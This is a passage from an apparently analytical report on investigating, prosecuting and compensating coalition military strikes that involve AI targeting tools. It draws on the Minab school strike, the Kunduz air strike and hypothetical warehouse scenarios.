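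Neither government appears to have published findings on the cause. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that data compiled by the US Congressional Research Service listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses. The data confirm that the jets were lost to friendly fire but do not explain why it happened. The public also cannot tell whether Kuwait disciplined the pilot.

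Investigators can identify who fired before they can explain why. On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz, and by the next day CENTCOM had attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). One government has both aircraft, both crews and their records, so it can investigate without another government's permission, but it still has to find out why one pilot targeted another.

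The New Lines headline presents the Kuwait shootdown as a warning about AI, but the article gives no evidence that AI was involved and acknowledges that the public may never learn whether software or people were at fault. Investigators should be wary of calling every failure of a complicated weapon an AI failure, since a broken transponder and a badly trained classifier need different repairs.

### The school in Minab

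The hardest recent case to classify this way was not strictly a coalition mistake. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab during lessons. Death tolls vary, but *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the UN's investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children.

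President Trump at first blamed Iran for the school strike. Outsiders could refute that without access to classified files, because footage showed a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. They could also show that the building was a school. It had once stood inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, but satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). The Associated Press, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), reconstructed the morning of the attack from videos, human rights reports and interviews.

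Outsiders relied on leaks to learn what the Americans had believed about the building. Within two weeks, The New York Times reported a preliminary finding that CENTCOM had taken its coordinates from an outdated Defense Intelligence Agency entry, which treated the school as one of the base's buildings. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that investigators did not yet know why the outdated information had been used or who had failed to verify it.

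The formal investigation was meant to answer both questions. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the investigation would take months and include interviews with everyone from the planners to the people who carried out the strike. The Pentagon assigned it to a general from outside CENTCOM, whom it did not name. According to KEYT, members of Congress have said that the general submitted a first version in April and that CENTCOM had held it since. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that CENTCOM's commander told Congress in May that the investigation was "coming to an end".

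The investigation had not publicly concluded by 15 October, 229 days after the strike. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Twenty-five senators demanded the findings that month. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until at least after the 3 November elections, although it had been nearly finished for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays this account and an official's complaint to CNN that CENTCOM had "locked down the investigation".

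Appointing an outside general dealt with one source of bias, since the people who planned the strike did not write the report. But the command under investigation still controlled when others could read it. A coalition could make the same error by appointing a neutral investigator whose only instruction is to deliver the report to C's defence ministry.

### Whether AI contributed to the strike

Reporters asked about AI almost at once. Hegseth's office referred the question to CENTCOM, which declined to comment, citing the pending investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Later in March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the early speculation about AI was wrong. But by September, Bloomberg was reporting that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review had listed overreliance on AI among the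 causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery and staffing cuts, according to Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

These accounts may be compatible. People were responsible for maintaining the database. If a tool then took the school's coordinates from it and staff trusted the result, sources could blame the database, the tool or the staff while describing the same events. "Overreliance on AI" is also a finding about people, because somebody chose how far to rely on it.

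The phrase could cover at least four quite different situations in Minab:

- A vision model looked at recent images and marked the school as a military building. The proof would be the model's output and the image behind it.
- Software found the old database entry and put it on a target list without looking at the building at all. The proof would be a record of the query and its result.
- A person chose the school, but AI produced so many other targets that nobody had time to check this one. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, which is about 340 a day. The proof would be the time that each reviewer spent on the file.
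- The Pentagon had cut the staff who used to look for civilians, expecting software to replace them. The proof would be in budgets and staffing decisions made long before the war.

Outsiders have almost none of this evidence. Satellite images can prove that a wall exists, but not which records an analyst opened. The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, describes flaws in the targeting databases and an overlooked note that identified the building as a school. These details are useful evidence about the data, but they don't establish whether software hid the note, failed to search for it or had nothing to do with it. Some targeting experts quoted there would like more automation, such as checking every target against public maps and sending anomalies to a person. Such a check could help when a model merely repeats an old entry, but not when an officer has no time to read the warning.

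The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran reached a legal finding without settling the question of AI's role. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. In September, it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's view that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". The New Indian Express' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission described the school as "clearly identifiable". The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

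The mission could proceed because the duty to verify a target is the same whether a person or a program proposes it. But the difference is crucial for prevention. If the database was wrong, replacing the model would leave other schools in the same danger. If staff accepted whatever the model ranked highest, correcting one address would do little to prevent another mistake.

The same mission examined a strike on a sports hall in the Iranian city of Lamerd that killed 22 people. It identified the munitions as American precision strike missiles, but CENTCOM denies responsibility. Without access to launch records, investigators may be unable to establish even who fired.

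### Preserving the evidence

An inquiry into the warehouse strike could fail before it starts if the evidence disappears. A routine software update might replace A's model overnight. More innocently, a conscientious analyst who learns of the deaths might correct "weapons store" to "shelter" in the coalition's database, and an investigator who opened the file a month later would find nothing wrong. The partners should therefore save each item as it was at the time of the attack:

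| Evidence | Who holds it | How it could be lost | What to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | A | An update replaces it | The exact version, its thresholds, the image-processing software and any standing instructions |
| The images | B | Storage fills up and old footage goes | The images as B sent them and as the model received them |
| Database entries | The coalition | Somebody corrects them | A dated copy of every entry on the target |
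| The officer's screen | C | Nobody records it | What appeared, what the officer opened and for how long |
| Unused warnings | B, C or an aid agency | Nobody connects them to the strike | The results of a search for the address in every partner's files |
| Video and radio messages from the strike | B and C | Somebody records over them | The originals, with synchronised times |

The screen recording is easy to neglect because engineers usually keep logs of the software rather than of what people saw. A log might show that the system held the image's date, but only the recording shows whether the date was visible or two clicks away. If the officer asked a language model about the warehouse, the record should include the full questions and answers.

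All of this has to happen by default, before anybody suspects a mistake. The ministry learned of the Mosul allegation seven years after the strike, when it would have been far too late to start keeping records. Limited storage is a weak excuse for not keeping them. If the package for each target took up 2 gigabytes, excluding continuous drone video, the coalition would need 600 gigabytes a day for 300 targets, or about 219 terabytes a year, which is little for an organisation that runs its own data centres. Full video is much larger, so the partners might keep the hour around each strike and delete the rest on a schedule.

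B and C also need to know that A has presented the right model. A can give them a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the model's files, when it first installs each version. Any change to the files would almost certainly change the string. After the strike, A must produce files that match it. B and C can check the match without learning how the model works, though someone they trust has to compute the string from the files in use. The hash must also cover the thresholds and image-processing software, or A could present the right model with the wrong settings.

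A credible report of harm should trigger a hold on deletion in all three countries at once. To count as credible, a report need only give a time and place that roughly match a strike. If the partners wait until they believe the report, they will be deciding the case before they have preserved the evidence. The hold does not require them to stop using the model, but they should separately consider suspending any function that may have failed, such as labeling large roofed buildings.

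### Running the case again

Once the evidence is preserved, investigators can repeat the model's part of the decision, which they can't do with an analyst who now knows the outcome. They should first give the saved model the saved images. If it does not produce the label the officer saw, some setting or input is missing, and further tests would be unreliable. A language model may answer differently each time, so they might need to ask it the same question a hundred times and report how often it called the warehouse a weapons store.

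They can then change one thing at a time. In this invented set of results, the system flags any building that scores 0.80 or more:

| Model | Images | Score for "weapons store" | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version used in the strike | Three weeks old | 0.91 | Yes |
| Version used in the strike | Fresh | 0.22 | No |
| Previous version | Three weeks old | 0.74 | No |
| Previous version | Fresh | 0.15 | No |

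A would argue that the fault lies with B or C, because fresh images would have prevented the mistake. B and C would answer that the same old images caused no false alarm until A updated its model. Both observations are correct. Either fresh images or the earlier model would have prevented the flag, so the results can't justify a statement like "the model was 60 per cent responsible". To divide responsibility, the investigators would have to look at what each state had promised or owed, including whether A announced the update, whether the file showed the date of the images, and whether C could have sent a drone. The rerun is still useful because it can rule out explanations. If the fresh images had also scored 0.91, the age of the original images would no longer be much of a defence for A.

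Investigators need more than a rerun of the model to assess whether the label persuaded C's officer. They could give the file, mixed in with files on other buildings, to officers who have not heard about the strike, and show the label to only half of them. Suppose 16 of 20 approve the attack when they see the label and 9 of 20 when they don't. That would suggest that the label had a real influence on their decisions, although the difference could partly be chance in such small groups. It would also suggest that something else in the file was misleading, since nearly half of the officers who didn't see the label still approved the strike.

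The officers in the test would have more time and less fear than the officer who made the decision. Investigators can impose a time limit, but they cannot reproduce a night when C's troops were under attack. They should treat the test result as evidence about the file and the screen, and be careful about using it to judge the officer.

### Giving every contributor access

C will usually want to lead the inquiry because its officer approved the attack. A and B have a strong claim to take part, since C could otherwise choose the explanation that suits it. Each country could appoint one investigator, with a chair from a partner that contributed nothing to the strike. All three should receive the finished report on the same day, so that none can withhold it from the others. If the investigators disagree, the report should include the dissenter's reasons. After the Mosul strike, two governments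 reached their conclusions separately, and neither had to answer the other's evidence in a shared document.

Access means being able to test a partner's account. B's investigator should be able to ask A for another rerun, and A's should be able to question C's officer. The countries need not copy everything to do this, since A could let the others examine the model in its own laboratory and B could show its footage in a secure room. The investigators also need access to people outside the three governments. Anyone in the street could see that the school in Minab was a school, and in the warehouse case the aid agency may be the only witness that knew who was inside.

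A partner may refuse to cooperate if it fears that its staff will end up in another country's court. The coalition can reduce this fear by separating any disciplinary or criminal case from the safety inquiry, which would focus on what to change before the next strike. For example, C's officer might admit to never opening the images because the screen took 40 seconds to load them. That detail is very useful to the inquiry but embarrassing, and the officer is less likely to mention it if a prosecutor can quote the interview.

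The promise of protection should cover only what people say to the safety investigators. Logs, images and messages should go to both inquiries, because the officer could otherwise keep a damaging message out of the disciplinary case by discussing it in a protected interview. A disciplinary investigator can then interview the officer again, with a suspect's legal protections. Families may learn from the safety report that an officer skipped a check, then see the disciplinary case fail because the admission was unusable. Still, the promise is worth making, because officers who would otherwise stay silent can help investigators get the screen repaired, which matters more for the next family in a mislabelled building.

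A safety report also doesn't need proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the US Air Force publishes accident findings on a lower standard. After one of its aircraft made a forced landing in Oklahoma City in October 2025, the head of the accident board found "by a preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not, that the pilot had unintentionally activated the valve that shuts off fuel, according to AFSOC, the command that operated the aircraft. That finding is clear enough to justify changing a cockpit, though it falls well short of what a criminal conviction requires. It was also easier to publish than a coalition report would be, because the accident happened in the United States and involved no enemy, ally or secret source.

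### What secrecy prevents

Secrecy can stop an inquiry at several points. A may refuse to reveal how its model works, B may not want anyone to know how sharp its cameras are, and C may keep its rules of engagement from both. Partners normally need consent from the country that supplied classified material before they pass it on. One refusal can therefore keep a document from the other investigators, and from the public even if everyone else wants to publish.

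The Minab inquiry has shown that classification can also hide a report from its own country's public. NBC reported, in an article republished by Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*, that classifying the whole investigation would greatly limit access to it. Some of its contents presumably deserve protection, such as how the agency gathers intelligence on Iranian bases. It is much harder to see what an enemy would gain from learning whether software had proposed the school. Officials had already told a news agency anonymously that AI was part of the problem.

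The partners could agree in advance to publish a short statement after every confirmed mistake. It would give the time and place, the number of dead, the age of the newest information about the target, and whether a decision support system had proposed, ranked or labelled the target. For the warehouse, it might state that a model had labelled the building from images three weeks old and that nobody had looked again. These details would not reveal B's cameras or A's code. In rare cases even the age of the images could expose a gap in surveillance, so a state should be able to request a delay, with a fixed end date and a written reason that the other two can read.

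Investigators with security clearance from all three states could see more than the public and certify that the short statement matches the secret report. Their certificate would be most valuable if none of the three governments could dismiss them. If A won't show some evidence even to the investigators, its engineers could run the tests while the investigators watch, much as C could have tested the model before accepting it. This method's weakness is that A controls the machine, so B and C must have the hash before the strike.

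Legislatures can put pressure mainly on their own governments. A Senate draft of the annual US defence bill would have restricted three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he turned over details of the Minab strike, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026). C's parliament could put similar pressure on its own minister, but to get A's records it has to insist on a right to them before C accepts the model.

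If a state still refuses to answer a question, the investigators should publish the question and name the state. They should not treat the refusal as an admission, because B might be protecting a source rather than hiding something about the warehouse. But if the report said that B had declined to say whether it held other information about the building, B's own parliament would know which question to ask.

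## Judging individuals in different chains of command

An inquiry can explain why C's aircraft bombed the shelter without finding that anyone committed a crime. A criminal court judges one person's conduct and state of mind, and in a coalition each person may have known only part of what was wrong.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), defines two war crimes that could apply to a strike on the wrong building. One is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. The other is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. As a general rule, the statute requires both intent and knowledge. For a result such as civilian deaths, the accused must have wanted it or been aware that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. On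 the usual reading, knowing that it might happen is not enough.

C's officer believed that the warehouse held weapons. Under the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact rules out guilt if the person therefore lacked the required intent or knowledge, even if the mistake was unreasonable. A careless officer can therefore be innocent of a war crime even though that carelessness puts C in breach of its duty to verify the target. But the less reasonable a belief is, the harder it is to accept that the officer held it. If the officer had opened a picture of washing lines and children a minute before approving the strike, judges could infer that the officer no longer believed the warehouse held weapons.

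The people who supplied the label and the footage might be guilty of aiding a crime. The Rome Statute requires that they helped for the purpose of facilitating it, while customary law generally requires only that they knew they were helping. Either way, somebody must have committed or attempted the crime. If C's officer made an honest mistake, A's developer and B's analyst had no crime to assist. But if the developer deliberately mislabelled the shelter so that C would bomb it, the developer could be guilty, because a person can commit a crime through someone else who is innocent. West (2024) argues in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* that AI does not reduce the liability of a programmer or commander who means to commit a war crime.

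Commanders can also be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes. Under the customary rule West sets out, they are responsible if they knew or had reason to know of the crimes and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or punish the offenders. They must also have had effective control, meaning a real power to prevent or punish the crimes. This rule, too, applies only if a subordinate committed a crime.

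All of this is harder to prove when countries split the work. Suppose A's tester knows that the model mistakes crowded shelters for weapons stores, B's analyst has read that families live in the warehouse, and C's officer knows that an attack is imminent. Between them they know that C is about to kill civilians, but a criminal court cannot add their knowledge together. The tester has never heard of the warehouse, the analyst may not know that anyone plans to bomb it, and the officer doesn't know about the fault or the families.

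Control is also divided. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021), NATO had operational control of the international force in Afghanistan, but each country kept disciplinary command of its own troops. A coalition general in that position may be able to stop a strike but cannot court-martial the pilot, while the pilot's national superior can punish the pilot but may learn of the strike only afterwards. Nobody in C commands A's developer, and a model is not legally anyone's subordinate.

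### The Kunduz air strike

The best-known attempt to prosecute an officer for a coalition strike of this kind involved no AI. On 3 September 2009, insurgents in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers and killed one driver. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from a German base, and the insurgents enlisted villagers to siphon off fuel so that the tankers could move. Colonel Georg Klein commanded the base as part of the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF). Attacks on ISAF troops had increased that summer, and Klein had an intelligence warning that insurgents planned to attack the base with vehicles full of explosives.

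An Afghan informant reported the hijacking at about eight in the evening. Shortly after midnight, a surveillance aircraft found the tankers and sent back video of many people around them, but it soon ran low on fuel and left. ISAF headquarters would replace it only if troops were in contact with the enemy. Klein declared that they were, although they were not, and two American F-15s arrived at about 1.10 a.m. Their infrared cameras showed the people as dots of heat. Klein had a captain check with the informant through an interpreter at least seven times, and the informant kept answering that only insurgents were there.

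The American pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people. Klein refused and ordered them to bomb, though he chose smaller bombs than they had recommended. At 1.49 a.m. they dropped two 500-pound bombs. The dead included Abdul Bayan, aged twelve, and Nesarullah, aged eight, the sons of a local man named Abdul Hanan.

The seven calls all went to one informant, so they counted as a single source. The video matched what he said, but it showed people only as dots of heat, so nobody could have used it to check whether they were fighters or villagers.

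Nobody has established how many people died. An Afghan government commission counted 99 dead, 30 of them civilians. The UN mission in Afghanistan concluded that 74 civilians had died. A German parliamentary inquiry found reports ranging from 14 to 142 deaths. The closing decision of Germany's federal prosecutor (Generalbundesanwalt), *Ermittlungsverfahren gegen Oberst Klein und Hauptfeldwebel W* (2010), put the total at about 50 dead and injured, most of them probably Taliban, because only about 50 names appeared consistently on the various lists and that number fitted the video and the traces at the site. The prosecutor distrusted the longer lists, which relied on interviews with villagers who might have wanted money or repeated insurgent propaganda. Local people had removed the bodies by the time a German team reached the sandbank, nearly eleven hours after the strike.

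Germany made ex gratia payments of $5,000 each for 91 dead and 11 injured people, or $510,000 in total, although its own prosecutor put the dead and injured together at about 50.

### Why nobody stood trial

The federal prosecutor opened a formal investigation of Klein and a staff sergeant on 12 March 2010, after six months of preliminary inquiries, and closed it five weeks later. The main offence the prosecutor considered requires an attacker to expect with certainty that the attack will cause disproportionate civilian harm. The basic form of the offence does not require that any civilian be hurt, so the deaths could help to prove it only as evidence of what Klein had expected.

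Klein said he had expected to hit only insurgents. The prosecutor believed him, partly because the others in the command post gave the same account and nothing in the radio recordings contradicted it. It was also the middle of the night, and the nearest village was about 850 metres away.

The prosecutor then considered murder, because German law allows a charge under the ordinary criminal code when an element of a war crime is missing. He found that Klein's deliberate killing of people met the definition but that the law of war justified it. The tankers and the Taliban were lawful targets, and in the prosecutor's view Klein had taken every feasible precaution. The prosecutor also found that even several dozen foreseeable civilian deaths would not have been out of all proportion to the military advantage. This seems generous to Klein, given that the tankers were stuck in a river, but the prosecutor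 argued that the insurgents might have freed them and used them as bombs.

In August 2010, the German military closed its own preliminary inquiry after finding no evidence of a breach of discipline, as DW's *Kunduz colonel cleared* (2010) reported. The following year, however, the parliamentary inquiry found that Klein had broken some of ISAF's rules of engagement and should not have ordered the strike, although it considered his decision understandable. The prosecutor considered a breach of those rules irrelevant because ISAF had deliberately made them stricter than the law to protect civilians.

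### The 2016 civil ruling and the Hanan judgment

Hanan and another bereaved relative sued Germany for compensation. On 6 October 2016, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected their final appeal. It held that individuals cannot normally claim compensation directly under international law, because that right belongs to their state. It also held that German law on state liability does not cover harm that German forces do to foreigners in an armed conflict abroad. The claim would have failed even if it did, the court found, because Klein could not have foreseen that civilians were there and had not culpably broken any rule. The judges did not decide whether victims could ever sue Germany over an operation under NATO command. In November 2020, the Constitutional Court declined to take up the case (Talmon, 2021, *The Kunduz Air Strike and a Most Unusual Letter to the Editors*).

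Hanan's complaint to the European Court of Human Rights concerned only the criminal investigation. The prosecutor had closed the case four days after Hanan's lawyer filed a criminal complaint, without hearing Hanan. The court first had to decide whether Germany owed him an investigation under the European Convention on Human Rights. Britain, France and three Nordic countries argued that it did not, because the UN Security Council had ultimate authority over ISAF. Britain added that such a duty would inevitably mean assessing the role of allies outside the convention.

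In February 2021, the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany owed Hanan an investigation. International and German law both required one, and Germany had kept exclusive criminal jurisdiction over its troops. ISAF's agreement with the Afghan authorities prevented Afghanistan from prosecuting them, so nobody might have investigated if Germany had not. By the same reasoning, a European country that joins a coalition and keeps the sole right to try its own soldiers may also have to answer to the court for how it investigates them.

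The judges unanimously found that Germany's investigation had been good enough. They criticised Klein's involvement in some of the first interviews and site visits, but did not think it had spoiled the case, because nobody could have tampered with the radio recordings and infrared images. They also accepted that questioning the American pilots would have added nothing about what Klein believed. Mehta (2021), in *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR*, calls the finding in Germany's favour unconvincing. The decision not to question the pilots is easiest to defend if only Klein's state of mind mattered. The pilots had proposed a low pass, so they would have been useful witnesses on whether he had taken enough precautions, although the recordings preserved what they said at the time. The court did not rule on whether the strike itself violated the boys' right to life.

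### The responsibility gap

Many critics of military AI fear a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes a death and nobody can fairly be blamed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004. If a machine learns from experience, neither its maker nor its user may be able to predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame either. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He concluded that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine itself could fairly be held responsible for a war crime the weapon committed.

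Sparrow's argument applies less directly when the software only recommends a target, because a person still makes the decision. Blanchard and Bruun say that a model's outputs are still difficult to explain. They also see a problem of "many hands", because each output depends on choices by the people who designed, trained and used the system.

West considers the fear of a gap overblown. Civilian deaths in war have never automatically made somebody a criminal, so what matters is whether AI makes it harder than before to hold people liable. She would ask whether the commander reasonably understood the system, used it lawfully and for its intended purpose, and responded properly if it failed. These questions are a sensible test of whether an officer did the job well, but failing it does not prove a war crime. An officer who never understood the model may still have honestly believed its label.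 If people habitually defer to the machine, the officer's role can also be "ornamental", the term Bode (2025) uses in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*.

Lawmakers could narrow the gap by making recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk that the target is civilian) a crime. In the invented town where only 27 per cent of flagged buildings are weapons stores, an officer who knows that figure and bombs a building because of the flag alone takes a 73 per cent risk of hitting something else. The officer might be innocent under the present rule, because that risk is well short of certainty, but would have little defence to a charge of recklessness. The new offence would need to come with a duty to read the model's test results. Otherwise, an officer could avoid liability for the same strike by leaving the results unread.

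The main objection to the offence is that every attack carries some risk, and officers who fear prosecution may refuse lawful strikes or conceal mistakes. Limiting it to serious and unjustified risks of misidentifying the target would partly answer this objection. Ordinary homicide law might already cover some of these cases. The German prosecutor was prepared to apply it to Klein and stopped only after judging the strike lawful. But allies have different criminal codes, so the same conduct could be a crime for C's officer and not for B's.

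Military discipline can deal with failures that are not crimes. A superior can reprimand or remove an officer for skipping a required check without proving that the officer expected civilians to die. The weakness is that each military judges its own people. The German military found no breach by Klein, and parliament later disagreed but could not reopen the disciplinary case on behalf of the families. In a coalition, B has no power to discipline C's officer even if B's drone recorded the mistake.

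### Whether the machine or the coalition is to blame

The Kunduz case suggests that much of the gap has little to do with machines. One colonel gave the order, recordings preserved his side's conversation with the pilots, and no software proposed the target, yet nobody stood trial. Prosecutors dropped the case because Klein believed that no civilians were there. The outcome would probably have been the same if he had relied on output from A's model instead of an informant.

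Merging A, B and C into a single country would not close the gap either. One prosecutor could then question the tester, the analyst and the officer, compare their messages, and perhaps find that somebody had lied or had known much more than they admitted. But if everyone had acted honestly, there would still be no war crime. The requirement of intent therefore seems to explain most of the gap, and divided jurisdiction mainly makes it harder to find the rare person who did know.

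AI makes individuals harder to judge in some ways. A well-tested model can make a false belief look reasonable, and using AI spreads relevant knowledge among more people, some of whom work far from the war. But investigators can rerun a saved model, whereas an informant may forget what he saw, change his story or disappear.

### Who could try whom

Suppose the coalition has an agreement like ISAF's, under which each country alone can try its own personnel. If A's developers work in A, its ordinary courts have jurisdiction over them. The table covers the people closest to the warehouse strike and a coalition commander from a fourth country, D.

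| Person | Where a trial would probably take place | Evidence needed for a war-crimes conviction |
|---|---|---|
| A's tester or developer | A | Messages or code showing a deliberate attempt to have C attack civilians |
| A's official who lent the model | A | Proof that the official knew C would use it for war crimes and, under the Rome Statute, meant to help |
| B's analyst who held back the report | B | Access logs and messages showing that the analyst knew of the strike and kept quiet to help C attack civilians |
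| B's drone operator | B | Recordings showing that the operator knew C was committing a crime and kept guiding the bomb |
| C's approving officer | C | Screen recordings and messages showing that the officer knew the building was civilian or expected clearly excessive deaths |
| C's pilot | C | Cockpit video and radio showing that the pilot recognised the target as civilian before the attack |
| The coalition commander | D | Proof of a crime by C's officer, effective control over that officer, and a failure to prevent or punish it |

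If C's officer ignored a warning about children in the yard, the case against them is the strongest. The radio recording would prove that the officer heard the warning, but the prosecutor must also show that the officer believed it. If the officer still thought weapons were inside, the prosecutor would have to prove that the officer knew the expected deaths were clearly excessive. An officer who dismissed the warning as a mistake might not be guilty of a war crime, but C would have good grounds to remove them from command.

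If A's tester concealed the model's fault, the tester could face dismissal or a charge under A's law. A war-crimes conviction is unlikely, because the tester did not know how or where C would use the model. If the only problem was that the footage was three weeks old, probably nobody committed a war crime, although C could discipline the officer for not checking the date.

Other courts might be able to act. The ICC generally has jurisdiction if the accused person's country, or the country where the strike took place, is a member, but it leaves a case to national authorities unless they are unwilling or unable to genuinely investigate or prosecute it. ISAF's agreement also barred anyone from surrendering its personnel to an international court without their government's consent. German prosecutors can pursue war crimes committed anywhere in the world, but they would still need A's test records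 and B's recordings. In the Kunduz case, they had no legal power to investigate in Afghanistan and had to rely heavily on reports by the military, the UN and the Afghan authorities.

### Naming an accountable officer in each state

The United States drafted a declaration on military AI, which 54 countries had endorsed when West wrote in 2024. It calls for AI to operate within "a responsible human chain of command and control". A coalition has several such chains, so before an operation begins, each country could name one officer to answer for its part of the shared system.

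*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes Australian doctrine as giving a commander responsibility, authority and accountability together. Each country's named officer should also have all three, because an officer who answers for a model but cannot switch it off is only a convenient person to blame. A's officer would approve each version, tell partners about known faults and have the power to withdraw the model. B's officer would make sure that images carry their dates, that staff search B's other files for the target's address, and that warnings reach C. C's officer would make sure that those who approve strikes have a lawyer, the test results and enough time. These officers would answer for how their country runs its part of the system, while the analyst who adopts a recommendation answers for the evidence on that target.

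Naming these officers would also make it easier to prove who knew what. If A's tester had to report every serious fault to A's officer, and the officer had to acknowledge each report, the officer could not later claim never to have heard of the problem with shelters. If the report never arrived, the tester would have broken a clear duty. A could discipline either of them without proving that they wanted anyone to die.

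Signing a form would not by itself make a named officer guilty of a war crime, because a court would still need proof of intent or knowledge. C would also gain no power to punish A's officer, but it could insist from the start that the officer give evidence to a joint inquiry, even after changing posts or leaving the armed forces.

The arrangement could tempt officers to avoid bad news. The partners could reduce this risk by sending every test report to all three named officers at once, so that none could quietly leave it unread. The partners would also need deputies and written handovers, because targeting continues around the clock and officers change posts. If A's officer hands over at noon and a new version of the model goes live at one, the record has to show whether the outgoing or incoming officer approved it.

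## Compensating victims and dividing the cost

The families of the ten people who died in the warehouse may have a right to compensation even if no officer is ever punished. A, B and C then have to decide how much each pays. The two questions need separate answers, because if families first had to prove each government's share, they could wait years while the governments argued.

### Claiming from one state or from all three

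Article 47 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles covers cases where several states are responsible for the same wrongful act. An injured state can hold each of them responsible, and no state's responsibility is reduced because others share it. But the injured state cannot recover more than the damage it suffered. If the damage comes to €1,000,000 and state A has already paid €300,000, state C owes at most €700,000.

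The article suits a strike that A, B and C plan and carry out together. More often, C alone commits the strike, and any wrong by A or B is separate, such as releasing a model with a known fault. The Commission would then judge each state on its own conduct, which would not necessarily reduce the compensation each owes. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Yugoslavia had apparently laid the mines that damaged the British ships, and Albania had failed to warn of them. Nobody suggested that Yugoslavia's role made Albania less responsible. However, the Commission wrote that states that merely assist should not necessarily pay for all the consequences.

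Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues (2020), an Amsterdam-based group, want states to be held responsible for helping when they "should have known" of the wrong. Their *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* also require every state that shares responsibility for an "indivisible injury" to make full reparation, unless its contribution was negligible. An injury is indivisible when the harm cannot be separated into the parts each state caused. Individuals can claim too, if the broken obligation was owed to them personally, as human rights obligations are.

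One argument for making any one of the countries pay full compensation is that victims can rarely sue everyone involved and should not have to prove how much damage each did. Another is that governments facing the whole bill have a reason to agree on their shares in advance.

The principles are guidance, and they do not separate existing law from proposals for new law. Some of the practice they draw on is only what claimants have argued, as in Serbia and Montenegro's case against ten NATO members over the Kosovo air war. *On the Benefit of Reinventing the Wheel* (2020) objects that the principles further complicate an already complex subject. Boutin, who helped draft them, had written a year earlier that it was debatable whether an assisting state owes the full sum. She found the argument for full payment stronger where the help was critical, as A's might be if its model first singled out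 the warehouse.

Together, the principles could require A to pay the families the full €1,000,000 even if A did not know, but should have known, that C's checks were unlawfully poor. That would protect the families well, but few governments would lend a model on those terms unless their partners had promised to reimburse part of the payment.

When several states are before the same court, the judges can divide the compensation themselves, and a state that exposes someone to harm can owe more than the state that inflicts it. The European Court of Human Rights divided compensation between Belgium and Greece after Belgium sent an asylum seeker to Greece, which held him in inhumane conditions. Nollkaemper and colleagues note that Belgium had to pay considerably more than Greece.

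### Obstacles in national courts

Most families would have to start in a national court, where they would first have to show that they can sue at all. As the Kunduz relatives found, the right to compensation under international law normally belongs to the victims' state. The government of the country where the warehouse stood could claim for the families, but it might prefer not to if it had invited the coalition in.

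One of the responsible parties may also be immune from suit. The Dutch courts could not hear claims against the United Nations over Srebrenica, so the Netherlands had to pay alone. In 2019 its Supreme Court held it liable for denying the male refugees in the UN compound a 10 per cent chance of escaping inhumane treatment and execution by the Bosnian Serbs. A commission has since granted 2,374 of 8,135 claims and paid a little over €25 million to relatives of 612 victims. If a court applied this reasoning to the warehouse report that B did not share, it would ask how likely C was to have called off the strike after reading it.

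Another country may hold the evidence. In the Hawija case, the Dutch government said it could not produce the target file or the damage estimates for similar strikes, because most of this was classified information held by the United States. PAX's *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case* reports that the court asked a different set of judges to assess that argument. If they accept it, the court may have to decide the case on incomplete evidence. C could likewise argue that it cannot produce evidence about A's model because A holds that information and has classified it.

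In *Unravelling a Paradox of Shared Responsibility*, Nollkaemper sees a wider gap between the rules of international law, which increasingly allow for shared responsibility, and the courts that have to apply them.

### The Dutch ruling on Chora

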